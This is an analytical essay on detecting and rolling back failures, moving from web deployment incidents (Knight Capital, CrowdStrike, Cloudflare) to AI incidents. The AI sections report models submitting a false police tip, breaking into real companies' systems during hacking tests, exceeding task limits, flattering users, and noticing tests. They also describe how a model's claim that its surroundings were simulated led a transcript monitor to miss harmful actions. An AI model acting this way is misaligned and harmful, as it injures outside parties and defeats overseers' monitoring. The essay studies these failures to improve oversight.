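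A canary run at night will probably miss a fault that appears only under heavy load, and a half-hour canary cannot test a video-processing job that takes an hour. Other faults produce no error. If the new version charges the wrong postage but displays the page correctly, the server records the request as a success. Limiting the canary to 1 percent of users does not always limit the harm to 1 percent. A faulty canary could leak the entire customer database, and Google's engineers note that their calculation of a canary's potential harm does not cover such cases.

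Few companies have published estimates of how many failures canaries prevent. According to Google Cloud, the navigation app Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those users would notice. Google owns Waze and was promoting a canary tool at the time, so the estimate is hardly independent. Even by this estimate, three quarters of incidents need other safeguards.

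### The error budget

Teams that make frequent releases decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service aims to work 99.9 percent of the time, the remaining 0.1 percent is its error budget. This allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, *Site Reliability Engineering*, 2016). When only part of a service fails, counting failed requests works better. With the same target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail on 1,000 of them.

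The budget also controls how fast a team may release. Under the policy Thurgood describes, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The team must work on reliability if its own code caused the excess, but it may keep building features if the cause was, say, a company-wide network failure. Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget requires a postmortem with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause.

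This rule settles in advance a recurring dispute between developers, who want to release new features, and operators, who want a stable service. Without a rule, the more senior or more stubborn side tends to win. Thurgood's policy sends disagreements about the calculation to the chief technology officer, but a team can't release its next feature just by declaring it too important to wait.

Canaries make the error budget last longer. Google's hypothetical version, which fails on 20 percent of requests, would use up a month's budget in 3.6 hours if it served all traffic, but in 72 hours if it served only 5 percent. Tighter targets leave less time to react. A target of 99.99 percent allows 4.3 minutes of full outage a month, and 99.999 percent, which Azure aims for, allows about 26 seconds. An engineer could easily take that long to read the alert, so rollback at this level has to be automatic.

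An error budget makes sense when failures are small and a service can make up for them. An outage stops counting against the budget after four weeks, and the team can then start releasing again. This is reasonable for an online game, the service in Thurgood's example, but a company that has leaked its customers' medical records cannot restore their privacy by running well for four weeks.

### What studies of continuous deployment have found

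Savor and colleagues studied continuous deployment at OANDA, a currency-trading company in Toronto, over five years, and at Facebook from 2008 to 2014, when Facebook's software staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold. Using nearly 1.2 million recorded code changes at Facebook, along with other data from the companies, they found that neither developer productivity nor software quality suffered. Developers preferred faster deployment. Support from senior managers seemed essential, particularly after a major failure, when companies tend to return to slower methods.

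The study is encouraging but can't show that continuous deployment caused these results. Facebook's tools, staff and income all changed during those seven years, and there was no comparable company that released slowly. OANDA offered a closer comparison, because several large banks ran customised copies of its trading software and refused continuous updates. Two of the six authors worked at Facebook and another at OANDA. The sample did not include companies that tried continuous deployment and gave it up.

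Facebook's practice was also less continuous than the title suggests. Facebook engineers later wrote that by 2016 a weekly release sometimes contained 10,000 changes, more than their release staff could keep handling. They then moved the website to a "quasi-continuous" system, which released tens to hundreds of changes together every few hours (InfoQ, 2017). The 2016 study is therefore better evidence that a company can grow quickly while releasing often than evidence that it should release every change separately. The deployment system at Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since reached more than 100,000 deployments a week across over 10,000 services, according to @Scale's *Conveyor*.

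Li and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether a program can detect a bad release and stop it. Their system, Gandalf, monitors Azure, where more than 300 deployments take place each day. Machines in a large cloud are always failing for various reasons, so Gandalf must determine whether a release caused a particular fault and, if so, which release. It checks whether the faults began after an update and occurred on the updated machines, then estimates whether the damage is serious enough to stop the release. A fast part compares the hour before each update with the hour after, while a slower part searches 30 days of data for faults that take longer to appear.

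In eight months, Microsoft's Gandalf system caught 155 critical failures, more than four a week, early in the rollout of software that runs customers' virtual machines. The changes had already passed Microsoft's tests. About 92 percent of Gandalf's alarms were correct, which implies roughly 13 false alarms. No bad release of this software caused a major outage during the period. Most catastrophic faults appeared within an hour, but one took more than 32 hours to detect because it emerged slowly, without any sudden rise in errors.

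All but one of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft. Nobody knows how many of the 155 failures would have become major outages without Gandalf. Its reported recall, the share of bad releases it caught, was 100 percent for the virtual-machine software, but this means only that no *major* outage got past it. For Azure's management services, the paper reports two misses, two false alarms, 94.9 percent precision and 99.8 percent recall. Those numbers are inconsistent under the usual definitions. Two false alarms at that precision imply about 37 correct alarms, and with two misses the recall would be about 95 percent. The 99.8 percent figure may also count harmless releases that Gandalf correctly let through.

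Few companies have Microsoft's resources, and the best-known evidence on ordinary software teams comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people in the industry each year. Its four traditional measures are how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail, and how long the team needs to restore service. DORA (2025) reports that it has officially added a fifth, which counts unplanned deployments made to repair faults.

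DORA found that teams that deploy often also tend to have more stable software, but the share of changes that fail fits this pattern less well. RedMonk (2025), a software industry analysis firm, notes that this share consistently behaved differently from DORA's other three measures. In contrast to the general pattern, DORA's 2025 survey linked AI use to both faster delivery and less stability, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* (2025).

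All these results come from people's reports about their own teams. Respondents may not know how often their team's changes fail, may not count a brief outage as a failure, or may want their team to look good. DORA also redrew its performance groups each year from that year's answers, so a team could move from "elite" to "high" without getting worse. RedMonk notes that many companies nevertheless treated the groups as a scorecard.

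Automatic records avoid some of these problems. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that builds and tests software, found that only 70.8 percent of runs on its customers' main code succeeded, and that a typical team took 72 minutes to recover from a failed run. Most of these failures never reach users, so the figures don't contradict DORA's. They suggest that an ordinary team takes longer to repair a fault than to return to the old version, even when the code is still fresh in the developers' minds.

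### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release caused 45 minutes of unintended trading that cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

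Knight was preparing its order-sending software for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July, it installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and no second person checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so orders using that setting worked correctly on seven servers but started the old function on the eighth.

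Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted those shares, but did not retest Power Peg. When the function started running in 2012, it kept trading after orders had been filled, and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on the warning. Once trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusual position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen could not stop the trading automatically. In its announcement of the case, the SEC pointed to several missing controls, including a comparison of the orders leaving the system with those entering it.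 Installing the code in stages had not helped much either, because the new code received no real orders for the exchange's programme until it opened on 1 August.

Knight's attempted rollback made the failure worse. While trading continued, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers went back to the old code, so the reused setting started Power Peg on them too. The old code had been safe only as long as customers' orders did not contain that setting.

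The trades still stood after Knight stopped the orders. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion it did not own, and it lost money getting out of both positions. The losses brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). By July 2013 its parent company had combined with another trading firm.

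Knight had also failed to learn enough from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 it left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a test-data check to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC judged that Knight had tried only to prevent the same problem from recurring.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks. The company regularly sends this software small files describing what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight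 million devices had crashed by then.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The new file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read a twenty-first from memory where none existed, Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the software had never needed to look there. In a passage quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company acknowledged that it had no test for a file that required a particular value there. It had relied on tests from March, before such a file existed.

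A canary release would almost certainly have exposed the fault, since the machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of them first, roughly 80,000 might have crashed instead of eight million. The company released its main program in stages but sent these smaller files to everyone at once. The files looked less dangerous because they contained instructions for the program to read and no program code.

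Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. Many machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. The number of machines connected to CrowdStrike passed 97 percent of its previous level by 24 July and reached about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Those percentages include the many machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back online was lower.

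Correcting the software itself took even longer. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company added a check for missing values on 25 July and expected to make it generally available on 9 August, three weeks after the failure. Its other remedies included releasing the smaller files in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*.

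### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions made the database write duplicate entries into a file that helps detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a size limit and made the software fail, according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2025). From 11:20 UTC, visitors to many websites saw error pages.

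ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, detected widespread errors within minutes, but the cause was harder to find. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the system rebuilt the file every few minutes, and only some versions were correct. The engineers eventually restored an earlier version, and traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, according to Plushcap's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025) gives 17:06 as the time of full recovery. In a post the following month, Cloudflare (2025) put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, an hour less than the 14:30 recovery time suggests.

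Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, caused by a different fault. It was gradually releasing a firewall change to protect customers from a serious, industry-wide weakness in React, a widely used web-programming tool. An internal testing tool could not handle the new setting, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that changed every machine at once (Red Hot Cyber). This second change triggered a fault in an older part of the network (Cyber Daily). Sites handling about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change (Cloudflare, 2025).

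A 25-minute rollback is very fast by aviation standards, but Cloudflare took longer to apply the wider lesson of its November outage. A configuration change can be as dangerous as new code, so it should also reach a few machines first. Seventeen days after that outage, Cloudflare was not yet releasing all configuration changes this way. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* focused on this repeated danger. On 19 December Cloudflare described a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which gave work on the problem priority over everything else.

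Cloudflare and CrowdStrike have good reason to update every machine quickly, because they protect customers against attackers and a fix that takes 17 hours to spread leaves some customers exposed for that long. Thurgood's error-budget policy similarly lets security fixes continue when other releases stop. But a staged rollout can take much less than a day. Even a canary lasting a few minutes would probably have caught both CrowdStrike's fault and Cloudflare's December fault, because both appeared quickly.

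Cloudflare's rollbacks undid more of the damage than CrowdStrike's did, because Cloudflare's customers did not have to repair their own machines. The rollbacks still could not recover the orders, bookings or messages that failed to arrive during the outage. A shop may get some of those orders later, when customers try again, but it can't tell how many went to a competitor.

### What made the loop work

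Continuous deployment works best when a single failure does little harm. If a web page fails to load, the user can usually reload it, so a web company can reasonably use a few of its customers to find faults its tests missed. OANDA handled billions of dollars a day, so it first released updates to a demonstration system where people traded with virtual money. This system had more users than the real one, which let OANDA learn from heavy use without risking anyone's savings. Knight, by contrast, first tried its new code on orders of that kind in the live market.

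The failure also has to produce a signal that engineers can see quickly. Crashes and error pages do, and they are easy to count. A fault that develops slowly can reach every region before anyone notices, and a wrong answer that looks normal may never appear in the error count. Knight's 97 emails provided a quick signal, but nobody had arranged to use them.

Finally, engineers need a version they know works and a way to get it back onto the machines. Yesterday's website is usually a safe choice because it worked yesterday and little else has changed since. Small releases help, because the old program may no longer work after a large change to the database or to the orders that customers send. The company must also still control the machines. Cloudflare could restore the old file across its own network, but CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many of their computers by hand.

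## Noticing that an AI system has failed

When an AI system fails, noticing the failure is often the slowest step in learning from it. Aviation authorities usually learn of a crash within hours, and a web company can detect a bad release within minutes. But in 2026, AI developers repeatedly took months to discover that their models had interfered with other people's computers.

Responding to a failure can take much less time than noticing it. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but the access had been open for several weeks.

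### Why AI failures are often quiet

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page described no suspect. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

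Nothing crashed, the form went through, and the text read like a real tip, so a program that counts errors would have recorded a success. Users may even like a fault, such as the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o in 2025.

An AI system can also harm people who do not know it is involved. A customer who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can complain to the company that runs it, but when Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, they had no reason to contact Anthropic. Their website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, which prevented harm but also made it less likely that anyone would ask where it came from. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

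Developers try to find failures before release, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could be tempted into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency, and left out the full results (quoted in Willison, 2025).

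The opposite confusion is just as dangerous. The Philadelphia police received a message that Anthropic thought Claude had probably written as example content, not to deceive anyone.

### Delays in 2026

The table separates the time a developer took to find a failure from the time it took to tell the people affected.

| Incident | Failure | Developer found it | Affected party told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
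| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Breach of the Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Not given | 10 September | 84 days |
| Breach of three companies (Google) | May | Not given | Google confirmed it in September | About four months |
| Breaches of three organisations during tests (Anthropic) | April for the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
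| Breach of another outside party during a test (Anthropic) | January | August | After discovery, date not given | At least six months |

The Philadelphia dates come from a police department statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, and Anthropic published the dates for its tests. The delays for Medicare and Google are less reliable because they come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, and not from a first-hand statement by either developer or the Australian government. Google may also have known about its incident well before confirming it.

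The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so immediate notification would have shortened the delay by only a ninth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal reporting deadlines start only once a company knows of an incident. This limits what they can achieve, since a company that never looks for incidents will have none to report.

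When a failure is discovered late, its cause stays in place longer. Anthropic told the police that it ended the testing process responsible when it discovered the tip, so the process apparently stayed in use for more than two months after the failure.

Delay can also lead to the loss of evidence. According to the TechRadar piece, organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. On that schedule, the Philadelphia police and the Australian government would have heard about their incidents about a week before the logs were deleted. The companies affected by Google's model would have heard after the logs were deleted, unless they had discovered the breach themselves.

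### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic found its most serious known incidents by rereading old transcripts, the records of what a model was told, what it wrote and what it did. It started this review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first results.

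The transcripts came from tests of hacking skill. In each test, Anthropic told a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic also mistakenly told the model that it had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had misunderstood each other about how the machines were connected.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs:

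- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It copied users' data and, in at least one run, apparently deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

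Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The evidence for the earliest incidents had been in Anthropic's records since April, and staff found it about a day after they started looking. The public library's security system removed the malicious software in less than an hour, but Anthropic did not discover that its model was responsible until the July review. Aviation had the same difficulty in 1974, when United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA.

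Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated reviewers to check only a sample of test transcripts afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. The Mythos 5 incident happened in a single run, so a 10 percent sample, for example, would have had a 90 percent chance of leaving it out.

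To save time, Anthropic used AI agents in its July search for transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and the agents missed some. Staff noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

That model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it. The command to stop did not work, again because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It then entered an outside party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. Like Knight Capital's 97 emails, its attempts to stop were a clear warning that had little effect.

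METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning its ability to detect a problem that exists. The January incident does not settle that disagreement, because it involved an earlier version of the model in a badly configured test. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the incident, so neither could have taken it into account.

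Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (1.9 percent) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that the search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A search that catches only 70 percent of such cases would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The milder incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, including the false tip, also show that there can be other failures even when a search finds no further serious breaches.

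**The revised explanation.** In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. It also based its "cautious optimism" partly on the research model's decision to stop.

By September it had tested those conclusions by restarting the models from points in the old transcripts and changing the evidence in front of them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop looked more like luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5 percent of reruns from the same point.

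Anthropic later attributed the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It conceded that what Claude had written did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic was probably right to publish quickly so that others would know, but its first analysis missed part of the failure. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

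### A common fault that ordinary monitoring missed

Rare events are hard to find in any industry, but in 2025 Anthropic also struggled to identify faults that affected a large share of its customers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three separate mistakes made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

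Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The other sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic had many of the safeguards that web companies use, including automated tests and an initial release of changes to a small canary group. In the online shop described earlier, a fault affecting 0.8 percent of requests would have stood out within about a minute, because engineers would have seen roughly 15 errors where they expected two. The shop's server could count those errors, but Claude still produced an answer and often recovered from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were describing.

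Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read customers' conversations, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

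Anthropic began correcting the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared, and the correction reached every platform by about 18 September, so the loop time was about 44 days. Anthropic had to act twice on the third fault. Willison (2025) quoted a company notice on 9 September that described a fault in two models as resolved. On 12 September, after more user complaints, Anthropic reversed the same change for a third model, Opus 3.

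Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. It also asked customers, who had been better at detecting this kind of failure than its earlier tests, to keep reporting problems.

### What AI developers have that airlines lacked

AI developers still have some advantages over accident investigators. A transcript can be more complete than a flight recording, with every instruction an AI agent received, every action it attempted and often its written reasoning. Researchers can also restart the model just before a mistake to see whether it makes the same one again, which investigators can't do with a pilot who died in a crash.

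The developer's records show everything an agent sent to another organisation's computer but may not show what happened there. This is one reason the people affected need to hear about an incident while they still have their own logs. A developer that has published a model's weights usually has no records of how other people use it.

The second advantage is heavy use, which exposes rare faults. A fault that appears once in ten million uses might go unseen for years in an aircraft, but it could appear dozens of times in 481 million transcripts. Finding it among them is difficult. The four breaches involved seven runs, about one in every 69 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. A reviewer that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000 would produce about 48,000 false alarms.

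People could not read that much text, but AI models can. Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, from Claude Code, can block an action before it happens, and another reads transcripts afterward. The table gives the share of each model's actions that the monitors flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
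| Claude Code monitor, before each action | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Transcript monitor, afterward | About 1% | About 50% | Share not given, but it flagged the incident |

The transcript monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had written that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its instructions, its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

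A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would take more computing and produce more false alarms. Anthropic's stricter filters for its released models would have blocked all three incidents, but the company does not use them in hacking tests because they would block the tests too. It has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and says they catch these incidents reliably. However, the company already knew about these incidents, and the next failure may look different.

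People also have to take warnings seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. The FAA's reviewers had done something similar with the flagged events near Washington.

### What to ask a developer

Anyone judging whether a company learns from its failures should first ask for the median time the company took to detect its known failures. The company should report this figure separately for minor and serious failures, because in a combined median, a thousand typing errors found within a minute could hide one breach found after six months.

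The median delay can mislead in two ways. First, it leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, so recent months nearly always look better than they were. Failures that both began and were discovered in September all have delays of less than 30 days, while September failures that take longer to find will turn up later. Second, a company that searches its old records thoroughly will raise its median. Anthropic's known delays got longer when it discovered the January incident, but if it had not searched, it would have looked better and been less safe.

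For this reason, it also matters who found each failure. Users noticed the 2025 faults first, an outsider reported the contractors, and Anthropic searched its hacking tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found the false tip itself. If outsiders find most of a company's failures, its monitoring is probably weak, although it may take outside reports seriously. The US congressman Greg Casar has pressed Anthropic on its internal rules for when staff must report an incident to senior managers, the people affected and the government.

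Finally, the company should say what share of its models' activity it monitors, whether it does so in time to intervene, and what it leaves out. By September 2026 Anthropic's monitoring covered nearly all internal use of its agents, but the breaches had happened in outside tests, which its earlier work had largely missed. Coverage is also hard to interpret without a catch rate, the share of failures in monitored activity that the monitoring detects. A company can estimate this rate by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts. If it monitors 95 percent of activity and catches half of the failures there, it still misses more than half of all failures.

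## Stopping an AI system and undoing what it did

A developer that has noticed a failure can often stop it long before anyone can explain it. Web companies do this by rollback, which usually ends the trouble because the new version caused it. With AI, "rollback" can mean four different actions:

- Restoring an earlier model: the developer sends users' requests to the previous version again.
- Restricting access or tools: the developer keeps the model but limits who can use it or what it can reach, for example by cutting its internet connection.
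- Halting training: the developer stops work on a model that is still in development.
- Reversing effects in the world: somebody repairs what the model has already done, for example by recovering a deleted file.

A developer may be able to stop an AI system but not undo what it did, or the reverse. This depends mainly on whose computers the model runs on and what the model can access from them.

| | Model on the developer's computers | Weights that others have downloaded | Agent acting on other people's systems |
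|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | Yes, if a safe one exists | Only for people who choose to switch | Yes, but this changes only future actions |
| Restrict access or tools | Yes | No | Yes, while the developer still runs the agent |
| Halt training | Yes, but released models keep running | Only the developer's own training, since anyone with a copy can continue | Yes, and this stops the harm itself if the agent is acting during training |
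| Reverse effects | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, with help from the systems' owners |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. After the April 2025 update, the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

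OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. It combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

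Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked the model's safety, and had experts talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the good test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

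An A/B test works much like a canary release, but a larger test might not have exposed ChatGPT's flattery. People enjoy flattery, so more users would probably have produced more approval, whereas in the online shop, more customers would have produced more errors and made the fault easier to see.

OpenAI began rolling out the flattering version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The flattering version was in use for about five days, and OpenAI took roughly three of them to realize it needed to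 act.

OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollback could not undo those conversations or give a job back to someone who had resigned on the model's advice. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its reports how many people acted on such advice. If the model led one in a million weekly users into a serious mistake, that would be about 500 people a week. The online shop can look up whom it overcharged and refund them, but OpenAI had no such list of the people its model had harmed. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little reason to suspect that their chatbot had changed.

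### When users want the old model back

Four months later, OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period, and that old conversations with GPT-4o would now open in GPT-5.

Thousands of users reportedly complained. Some had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners (Goldman, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025). By 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025).

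OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. When it announced the retirement 15 days earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that the company had used the complaints to improve the personality of its newer models. The model remained available to outside programs through the API after its retirement from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

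I think OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August shows that dependence makes a model harder to withdraw. Users might have accepted a withdrawal for safety, as passengers do when an airline cancels a flight, but OpenAI had not told anyone that GPT-4o was dangerous. Passengers will usually take another aircraft, whereas people who had confided in GPT-4o did not regard GPT-5 as a substitute. Companies that build products on a model also need time to move to another one. The longer a faulty model stays in use, the more people a withdrawal will hurt, so a developer needs an acceptable replacement as well as a way to switch the old model off.

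### Weights already downloaded

OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o because users never had a copy of it. They sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw the model.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete working copy that can run on a computer with no internet connection. The developer can slow the spread by deleting the weights from its own website and asking other sites to do the same, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Regulators can ground an aircraft type because they know who operates it, but nobody keeps a register of downloaded models, and the developer usually doesn't know who has copies.

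Publishing a corrected version helps with ordinary mistakes, because most people will want the better model. It is much less useful against deliberate misuse, since a criminal who finds the old version more helpful will keep it and can train it further to remove built-in safeguards.

This permanence also has benefits. Researchers can study published weights without permission, and no company can take the model away from people who rely on it, as OpenAI did in August 2025. These benefits may well outweigh the risks for a weak model. The developer of a strong model has to be right about the dangers before publishing the weights, because it won't be able to act on what it learns later.

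A developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model only while nobody else has a copy. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses that control, as it does when it releases a model for download. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights better.

### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

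Researchers were planning for withdrawals well before the failures of 2026. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes what developers could do if a model proved dangerous after release. Developers could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability such as internet access, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper advises them to keep control over access, set up teams to prepare these measures, and agree with customers in advance that the measures might be used. It doesn't cover models with published weights, where such restrictions are largely unenforceable.

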